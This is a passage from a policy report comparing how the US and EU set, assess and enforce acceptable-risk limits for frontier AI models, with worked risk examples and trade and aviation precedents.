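The AI Act contains no number for acceptable risk, and under the Code each signatory sets and justifies its own risk acceptance criteria. Under the Code, each signatory's safety framework must also outline the safeguards it would need at each risk tier and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the signatory confirming the framework.

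The company then has to apply its criteria to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and, on that basis, whether to go on developing, selling or using it, under the fourth commitment in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. METR, a research group that tests AI models, outlined a framework that would fit the Code (METR, 2025). In it, a company compares its results with its risk tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable.

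CSET considers it critical that companies set the criteria in advance, because they then cannot relax their tolerance when a launch is near. But the Code lets a company revise its framework, so it can still loosen its limit between models if it records what it changed and why.

The AI Office could also disagree with a company's limit. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the office can now test models and demand that a company reduce a risk. If the office rejected several companies' criteria as too lax, those decisions would together set something like a European limit. It does not seem to have rejected any so far.

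### The American pact of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control:

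1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
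4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the four layers sets an acceptable level of risk. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had already committed to, some of what they promised.

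The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and the people involved seem to disagree about whether anything should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

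Four of the six companies had already accepted the Code's safety chapter, and the accord adds the other two, Meta and Nvidia. It also commits Meta to some form of outside assessment, which the American government's allies in industry had fought to keep out of the Code. But the accord's auditor has a narrower job, assessing whether a company's controls work, whereas the Code's outside evaluators test the model itself for dangerous capabilities.

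### What CAISI can and cannot do

CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department, is the nearest American equivalent to the AI Office's evaluation unit. In May 2026, the department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies share early versions of their models, and CAISI leads the evaluations before the public gets access, as giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes.

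In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to voluntarily share their most advanced cyber models, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, leading developers went to the White House to review a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the details, according to Forlini (2026). If the framework contains a limit on risk, only the government and the participating companies know what it is.

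This secrecy would be a problem for any joint risk level, because European officials can't compare their requirements with an unpublished American standard, and the AI Office couldn't tell whether a model that passed the American review had met a strict or a loose standard.

CAISI's one practical advantage is that it can test a model before release if the developer agrees, whereas the AI Office normally receives the full report only when the model goes on sale. But unlike CAISI, the AI Office can legally demand access from a developer that refuses, and the Commission can then restrict the model. American law gives no federal agency a general power to hold back a frontier model because its risk is too high.

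The two arrangements may already affect each other. A signatory must explain in the framework it gives the AI Office whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed with a model. If a company had agreed to delay a launch whenever CAISI raised serious concerns, it would have to describe that agreement in its framework.

### Which harms count, and how bad must they be?

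The two sides largely agree on which kinds of harm to cover. Both the Code and the accord include cyberattacks and biological and chemical dangers. Loss of control is one of the four risks the Code requires companies to assess, and the accord partly covers it by asking companies to monitor alignment and prevent unintended hacking.

The two sides differ most clearly on harmful manipulation, which is compulsory under the Code but is not mentioned in accounts of the accord. Of the four risks, it would be the hardest to include in a joint level because the administration objects to European "censorship". A limit covering only the other three would still address most of the concerns in the Code's safety chapter.

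Severity is harder to settle because the sides define it differently. The Act requires a "significant impact" on the EU market and gives no figure. The US has no federal figure either, but two states have one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

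The state laws define how severe the harm must be but not how likely it is allowed to be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as requiring developers to set their own measurable thresholds. California and the EU both make companies state a limit but let them choose it, so California is closer to the EU than the federal government is.

### Probability, capability or safeguard?

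A limit could directly state the maximum acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For instance, a company might decide that it needs stronger safeguards once its model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen.

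A capability is much easier to test than a probability, but it is only a proxy for risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one is open to everyone and the other only to vetted hospitals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that a capability that looks harmless by itself can become a concern when combined with another. For example, a model that writes convincing emails is a modest worry, but a greater one if it can also find software flaws.

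Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common unit for measuring the risk of deliberate misuse. For each method of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model.

The same model could pass or fail a jointly fixed risk level depending on who gets to use it. In an invented case with 1,000 attempted attacks a year, each successful attack does $10 million of damage. Without AI, 1% succeed, causing $100 million of damage. With a model available to the public, 2% succeed, causing $200 million, so the model adds $100 million a year. If restricting the model to vetted customers cut its contribution to a fifth, it would add $20 million.

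Expected harm doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from steady, smaller losses. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster have the same expected cost, but few governments would treat them alike. A joint level meant to prevent disasters would probably need a separate limit on the probability of very large ones.

The unit also works better for some dangers than for others. Anterola and colleagues produced a worked calculation for cyberattacks, though many of its inputs are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on measuring harm and proposed tracking whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond the existing trend.

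The third option is to fix the required safeguards, and here the Code does set a common minimum. Every signatory must protect its model against a specified type of attacker, whatever level of risk the company itself considers acceptable. The American government might accept a shared security standard more readily than any other joint limit, since it also wants to keep China from getting the models.

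### The companies' own policies

In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the large developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They now use the resulting safety policies to help meet both the EU's rules and California's. If these policies agreed with one another, the two governments could adopt what they had in common.

The policies agree only in part. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR compared twelve of them and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds differ considerably, including those for cyberattacks.

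| Policy | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Capability |
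| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Capability |

Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same harm, so a common threshold looks feasible. But a model could reach "High" without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because being able to carry out an attack does not guarantee a large increase in actual damage. OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

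Anthropic's policy used to list cyberattacks as a possible danger without setting a threshold, and the February version dropped the category. Two months later, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A company can evidently act on a risk without a threshold, but outsiders then have nothing to check its decision against. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic must still give the AI Office acceptance criteria for cyber offence, whether or not they appear in its own policy.

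A joint level would have to specify how much risk is acceptable, and the policies are weakest on that question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That framework appears to be Google DeepMind's, judging by the threshold quoted in the evaluation. It did not define "severe harm" or specify how much risk was "acceptable", and it had no acceptance criteria for misalignment. The evaluation suggests stating the maximum risk as a probability and a severity.

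### Two assessors, one limit

As an invented example, suppose the US and the EU overcame these obstacles and both accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 per model per year that someone uses the model to cause a biological disaster. Suppose they also agreed on what counts as a disaster.

A developer gives CAISI and the AI Office the same test results for a new model. In the tests, the model sometimes helped beginners with difficult laboratory work, and testers occasionally got past its safeguards. Both think there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that a capable group seriously tries to use the model for such work, but they disagree about the rest.

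| Step | American assessor | European assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes a serious attempt | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| It gets past the safeguards | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| It then succeeds in causing a disaster | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Overall risk per year | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Decision at a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Approve | Refuse |

Each disagreement is only a factor of five, but multiplying the steps makes the final estimates differ by a factor of 25. Neither assessor has made an arithmetic mistake or ignored evidence. The example would also work with the nationalities swapped.

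Differences this large are realistic. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's figure measures something different and is best read as a lower bound, but an assessor who started from it would have a baseline about 30 times smaller, before considering what AI adds.

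The governments could agree on a rule for combining the estimates, but each rule amounts to a different limit.

| Rule | Estimate it produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The more cautious assessor decides | 1 in 2,000 | Refuse |
| The less cautious assessor decides | 1 in 50,000 | Approve |
| Average the two probabilities | About 1 in 3,800 | Refuse |
| Take the geometric mean (the square root of their product) | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit |
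| Use the lower estimate with a tenfold safety margin | 1 in 5,000 | Refuse |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours adequate safety margins, because both the risk and the effect of safeguards are uncertain. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle, particularly where the science does not yet allow a full assessment. An American government worried about falling behind China would probably want a smaller margin. The two sides could therefore agree on a risk level of 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about how large the safety margin should be.

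Waiting for evidence would not settle the matter either. If twenty such models ran for ten years and the higher estimate was right for all of them, there would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests comparing a risk model's predictions with real harm, and reviewing the risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears. That could work for cybercrime, which happens every day, but not for an event that both assessors expect less than once in a thousand years.

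### One model or all of them?

Under the Code, companies judge the risks "stemming from the model", so they assess each release separately. A risk limit for each model does not restrict how many models there may be.

In the same invented example, suppose 20 models are on sale, each exactly at the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a disaster in a year is 0.9999 to the 20th power, or about 0.998. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 0.2% (1 in 500) in a year and about 1 in 50 over ten years.

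The number of models may grow far beyond 20. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028. If all of them were at the limit, the total risk would be between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 33 a year. Most would probably be well below the limit, since many would no longer be at the frontier, but a per-model rule would not ensure this.

If the governments wanted the total risk to stay at 1 in 10,000, each of the 20 models could be allowed only about 1 in 200,000. The model in the example would then fail even on the lower estimate of 1 in 50,000. Someone would also have to divide the allowance among companies and decide what happens when there is a 21st model. An equal split among models would favour companies with many of them, while allocating it first come, first served would favour the companies already in the lead, most of which are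 American.

The risks from different models may also not be independent. If all 20 models had the same flaw, they might fail together, so disasters would be rarer but larger. If a group needs only one model to carry out an attack, adding a 20th similar model may hardly change the danger. Developers use this argument when they assess marginal risk, the difference their model makes compared with some baseline.

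Marginal risk is a reasonable idea, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers choose different baselines. If each company compares its model with what competitors have already released, it can truthfully report that it adds very little risk, even as overall risk rises with every round of releases. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection.

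Neither the EU nor the US has set a limit on total risk. The AI Office could add up the risks that signatories report, but the signatories' criteria are not comparable, so the sum would mean little.

### Who checks, and what happens when a model fails?

In both systems, the company makes the first estimate of the risk. They differ over who can challenge it.

The Code sets conditions for outside evaluators, including financial independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its report. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does leave these terms undefined, so two developers could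 both keep their promise with assessments of very different quality.

Trump also said he was considering a board of about ten people to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would sit on it or what it could order a company to do.

The two sides differ most on what happens once a model exceeds a limit. A signatory of the Code must not proceed, and if it does, the Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine. Under the accord, the company should fix the problem and its board should make sure it does, but there is no penalty if they do nothing. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this with the fines the same companies face in the EU.

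American companies sometimes hold back models voluntarily. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Several companies' policies set conditions for halting release or development, which makes them stricter on this point than the accord their executives signed. But companies can change their own conditions, and Anterola and colleagues worry that developers with looser thresholds put pressure on the rest to match them.

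### Which disagreements are about the level?

| Question | EU | US federal government | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Four compulsory risks, with no figure for severity | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking | Level: manipulation is the main gap |
| Form of the limit | Each company's own criteria, plus a common minimum for security | None published | Neither government has chosen one |
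| Each model or the total | Each model | Not addressed | Neither limits the total |
| Who estimates | The company | The company | Little |
| Who checks | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office | An auditor, and CAISI if the company agrees | Authority |
| What follows | The company must not proceed; the Commission can restrict or fine | The company should fix the problem; no legal penalty | Authority |

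The United States and the EU have disagreed little in public about how much risk is acceptable, mainly because neither has named an amount. Their visible differences are over whether to include manipulation among the risks, how severe a harm must be to count, and how much caution to apply when the evidence is thin. Negotiators could compromise on these or postpone them. For example, they could leave out manipulation and use the American states' figures for severity.

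The two sides are much further apart on authority. The EU has given a public body the power to inspect models and stop their sale, while the US government has given no such power even to its own testing centre. It would be odd for the US government to let the EU enforce a limit on American developers that the US will not enforce itself. A binding joint level would therefore require the US to change its domestic policy before the two sides could argue about whose regulator applies it.

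But the two kinds of disagreement can't be fully separated, because whoever estimates the risk partly sets the level. In the invented example, both governments had agreed to a level of 1 in 10,000, but which office estimated the risk mattered more to the developer because it changed the result by a factor of 25.

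## In what forms could the two sides still agree?

The United States and the EU could still agree on frontier AI risk in four ways. They could adopt one limit through an international body, accept each other's assessments, keep separate limits and compensate for the lost trade, or arrive at similar rules without signing anything. Several governments are pursuing an international body, while American legislators and companies are working on rules and limits of their own. The best evidence on accepting each other's assessments comes from trade in aircraft, and the best evidence on compensation comes from trade in beef.

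### One limit through an international body

In September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the UN, Finland and Norway launched the most widely supported proposal. The proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

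This is a cautious way to ask for a common limit. By signing, a government agrees only to explore the institution. The statement specifies no thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. But the first demand is stricter than the AI Act, which lets companies use their own testers.

Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, alongside leaders or ministers from 20 countries. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). But the developers on Epoch AI's list of the largest models all come from the United States, China, France or Saudi Arabia, and none of these countries was an original signatory. The US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

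Canada wants a more specific body, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In December he was still arguing that a board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The November open letter asking for full enforcement of the EU's rules also asked the EU to back Canada's board, Uuk reports.

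Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, compares the board to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate how its members regulate banks and markets. The FSB has no legal power over its members. They agree on standards, turn them into domestic rules, and review one another's results. The FSB already follows AI, and its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers about frontier models in Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*.

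The comparison is weaker than it sounds. National supervisors, not the FSB, examine banks. If Canada's board evaluated models itself, American companies would have to show an international body the secrets that their government does not want them to show the AI Office. The FSB also depends on members that can enforce what they agree. The US has several powerful bank regulators, but no agency with a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. A board that wrote testing standards and left the testing to CAISI and the AI Office would be closer to the FSB and easier for Washington to accept, but it would do less than a board that evaluated models itself.

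### The EU's efforts before and after the midterms

The EU has also worked through existing forums. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Access had become a problem because a US export ban had just forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto observed that the other members saw dependence on the US as a liability.

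Access to models could be part of a bargain, since Europeans want the models and Americans want looser rules. But this would be uncomfortable for the EU, because the US could withdraw access after the EU had changed its law.

The UN is a more open forum but probably a worse place to agree on a number. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, brought together more than 170 countries, according to EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). In October, Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, told the European Parliament that the EU wanted joint work on model evaluation, verification and peer review. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that lawmakers in that debate broadly supported cooperation with both the US and China but disagreed about how far to regulate at home.

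*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. They can share warnings without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, so this is probably the easiest part of the Finnish and Norwegian proposal to carry out.

The US midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU then renewed its push for a global pact, hoping that a weakened Trump and voters' hostility to technology companies would help. Von der Leyen saw a chance to raise global rules with the new Congress but expected slow progress, according to the same report. Brando Benifei, who chairs the European Parliament's delegation for relations with the US, also called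 for renewed cooperation with Congress (*European Parliament calls for renewed US ties after election ‘rebuke to Trump’*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

Congress is a poor partner for this kind of agreement, however, because the president conducts negotiations with other countries and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump's term runs until January 2029. Two weeks after the elections, in talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he again rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The US also chairs the G7 in 2027, which gives the administration considerable control over its agenda.

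Washington has its own international project, Pax Silica, an alliance to secure the AI supply chain. In November it wanted to widen this into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). So each side has an international project that the other fears would limit its own freedom to make rules.

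### Two earlier failures

The EU has given up a rule before in the hope of a global one. From January 2012 it made airlines pay for the carbon emissions of every flight to or from a European airport. A flight from San Francisco to London needed permits for the whole journey, including the part over America. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled this lawful because the charge applied only to airlines that chose to land in Europe. The EU now makes much the same argument for the AI Act.

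The US, China, India and Russia objected. China told its airlines not to take part, and Airbus said China was holding back aircraft orders. Congress passed a law letting the transportation secretary bar American airlines from complying, and President Obama signed it in November 2012. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had proposed to "stop the clock", suspending the charge on intercontinental flights for a year to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme.

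In 2016 the agency agreed on a scheme under which airlines buy offsets for the growth in their emissions above a baseline, instead of paying for everything they emit. It becomes compulsory for most international flights only in 2027. The EU kept extending its suspension, which was originally for one year, and in 2023 extended it until the end of 2026.

If the EU suspended the systemic-risk obligations while an international body worked on a common limit, it could likewise wait a long time and end up with a weaker rule. A decade's delay would also be more dangerous with AI than with emissions, because extra emissions add gradually to an existing problem, while an AI catastrophe could happen during the wait.

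In other respects the EU is in a stronger position now than it was in the dispute over the emissions charge. American airlines fought that charge in court and then had the support of Congress. Most American frontier developers have signed the Code, and a Democratic Congress is unlikely to forbid them to follow it. China and India also haven't joined the US in a campaign against the AI Act.

The other failure was the Trade and Technology Council, the forum that American officials praised in their 2022 paper on the draft Act. It started work in September 2021, and its AI work was serious but modest. In December 2022 the two sides published a joint roadmap for tools to measure how trustworthy and risky AI systems are, and in May 2023 they published a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions. At the council's last ministerial meeting, in April 2024, they announced a dialogue between the AI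 Office and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

None of this produced a rule that either side had to follow. The council had no power to change domestic law, and while officials were comparing definitions, the EU negotiated the AI Act on its own timetable. The Biden administration was far friendlier to the EU's aims than its successor, so hostility doesn't explain the lack of binding rules. Joint technical work will last only if both governments still have a reason to continue it after an election.

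### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, the two sides would not need the same rules. Each would accept some of the other's assessments as meeting its own.

Von der Leyen has pointed to aviation safety as a precedent. "We test planes before flying them," she told G7 leaders and technology executives in June 2026, according to Reuters, adding that the US and the EU lead the world in aviation safety and could "show the way also in AI". The two sides signed an aviation safety agreement in 2008, which has been in force since 2011.

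When Boeing designs an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that certificate, concentrating on matters where the European rules differ or the design is new and relying on the FAA for most of the rest. For an Airbus, the agencies swap roles. Each side can still set the level of safety it considers appropriate and act immediately if it sees a danger.

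Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, tested this trust. They killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. Investigators found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the software. The Europeans had therefore relied on an American assessment that Boeing had partly carried out itself.

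EASA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after the second crash, a day before the FAA did. It then did its own review and test flights and set some additional conditions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA about ten weeks later. EASA also said it would look more closely at future American designs. The US-EU aviation safety agreement survived because the Europeans had kept enough engineers and legal power to check aircraft themselves.

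For AI, a comparable arrangement could work like this:

1. A developer gives CAISI early access to a model, and CAISI tests it for cyber and biological dangers, using methods that the AI Office has accepted in advance.
2. CAISI sends the AI Office its results and enough detail to judge them, while the model's weights stay in the United States.
3. The AI Office tests only what CAISI has left out, such as harmful manipulation.
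4. Either side can stop relying on the other's tests if it loses confidence in them.

This would answer American objections better than any other form of agreement. Companies would expose fewer secrets to a foreign regulator, as both the Biden and Trump administrations have wanted, and would avoid duplicate tests. It would also help the AI Office, whose evaluation unit is small.

The main obstacle to mutual recognition is that the US issues no certificate for the EU to recognise. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, only tests models whose developers agree to it. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, it also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The EU would therefore be relying on an agency whose tasks include opposing rules like the EU's. The AI Act allows agreements under which foreign bodies carry out official assessments,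 but only for high-risk systems, which it regulates separately from the most capable models.

Aviation also gives both sides a reason to keep their promises, because Boeing needs European approval and Airbus needs American approval. AI has no such balance, because the EU would be accepting American tests of American models and would have little to offer in return except European tests of Mistral's models.

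Recognition can be slow even where the two sides have similar industries. In 1998 they agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but American officials long doubted that every EU country's inspectors met their standard, and the arrangement did not cover all member states until 2019. Frontier models are much harder to inspect than drug factories, and there is still no settled method for doing it.

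The aircraft comparison is weakest when an assessment is wrong. EASA could protect people in Europe from the 737 MAX by banning it from European airspace. If CAISI wrongly cleared a model that helped someone make a pathogen, withdrawing the model from the European market would not keep the disease out. Aviation regulators also learned from the first crash, though too late to prevent the second, whereas a regulator of frontier AI cannot plan to learn from the first catastrophe.

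### Separate levels with compensation

The two sides could also accept that they disagree. The EU would keep its stricter limit, the US would keep its looser one, and the EU would make up for at least some of the trade that American companies lost.

World trade law already lets each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) choose its own "appropriate level of protection" under a 1994 agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. According to the agreement, many governments also call this the acceptable level of risk. A country may aim for a lower risk than its trading partners accept, even zero, but it must base its measures on a scientific risk assessment and restrict trade no more than necessary.

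The long dispute over beef hormones shows how this works. American farmers give cattle growth hormones that US regulators consider safe. The EU banned meat from cattle treated with these hormones, and began applying the ban to imports in 1989. The US retaliated that year under Section 301 with 100% tariffs on about $100 million of European goods.

The dispute later moved to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body confirmed that the EU could choose stricter protection than the international standard, but ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban. Arbitrators calculated how much American exporters were losing, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the US to retaliate by that amount, $116.8 million a year. The US targeted products such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard.

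The EU then commissioned new studies and argued that it now complied. For five of the six hormones, it relied on a clause that allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. Neither side won outright, and they settled in 2009. The EU kept its ban and opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the US phased out its tariffs. Australia and others then took much of the quota, so in 2019 the EU reserved most of it for American producers.

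The beef dispute took 20 years to settle, but Europeans still don't eat hormone-treated beef, American ranchers sell them more untreated beef, and neither government had to admit that its science was wrong. A similar deal is attractive in the AI dispute because the US could get something for its companies without the EU weakening Article 55. For example, the EU might lower tariffs on other American goods.

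Compensation would be hard to calculate. The hormone ban blocked sales, so arbitrators could estimate the lost sales. Under the AI Act, American companies still sell their models in Europe, and nobody has measured what the systemic-risk obligations cost them. Trump complains mostly about fines, but a fine would lose much of its purpose if the EU compensated the US for it. The 1994 agreement also doesn't cover AI, so the two sides would first have to write an equivalent.

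A deeper problem is that the agreement defines the level of protection in terms of life and health within a country's own "territory". That works for beef, because if Americans accept a small risk from hormones, they bear it themselves, and Europeans who refuse the meat avoid it. A European limit on AI would give much less protection, because the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Bailey told the G20, according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

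Suppose the EU accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that a model helps to cause a pandemic, and the US accepts 1 in 1,000. A developer releases a model at the American limit but, because of the EU's ban, not in Europe. The ban stops only attackers who would have used the model from Europe and cannot get it another way. If those attackers accounted for a quarter of the risk, it would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,300. Europeans would still face more than seven times the risk the EU accepts, and would go without the model's benefits.

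The payment would also go in the wrong direction. In the hormone dispute, the EU compensated the US because the EU's stricter rule cost American exporters money. With a dangerous model, the looser rule puts people in other countries at risk, so the EU would have at least as good a claim to compensation. No trade agreement provides for such compensation, and no payment could make up for a harm such as a pandemic.

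Separate levels make more sense for harms that fall mostly in the country where a system is used. Biased recruitment software, for example, mainly harms applicants in the country where employers use it. Harmful manipulation only partly fits this description. A foreign group could use an American model to target European voters, but a chatbot that manipulates its own users does most of its damage where it is sold. The two sides could therefore keep different rules on manipulation, the compulsory risk on which they differ most, while looking for a common limit on the other compulsory risks.

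### Convergence without a treaty

Two American states have already passed laws that resemble parts of the Code. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents.

| | EU (the Act and the Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation above which the rules apply | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
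| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office; a summary is public where needed | Public |
| Outside evaluation | The default for signatories | Developers must disclose how far they used it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
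| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No |

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A company can write one framework and use most of it in the EU, California and New York. This convergence needs no agreement between governments and has continued throughout the trade conflict. But it aligns companies' paperwork more than the level of risk they accept, because California and the EU both let each company choose its own limit.

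The state laws are also at risk, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. And state politicians may be more interested in discussing other issues with Europe than catastrophic risks. A bipartisan group of state lawmakers visited Paris and Brussels that month. According to the Future of Life Institute, the German Marshall Fund reported on the trip and found that children's safety and red lines for high-risk AI were the most promising areas for early agreement.

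Federal law would matter more. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which the AI news publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
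- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms to outsiders, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act would be stricter than the EU's law, which doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model. If any of the three bills passed, the AI Office would have an American counterpart with legal powers, which mutual recognition now lacks. American officials would also find it harder to object to the principle of the EU's rules, though they could still say that only an American regulator should apply such rules to American companies.

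*Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) suggests that Europe could find partners on technology regulation among the new Democratic majorities. This is more convincing for domestic law, which Congress can write itself, than for a global pact. But the new majorities take office only in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump could also veto a bill that Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

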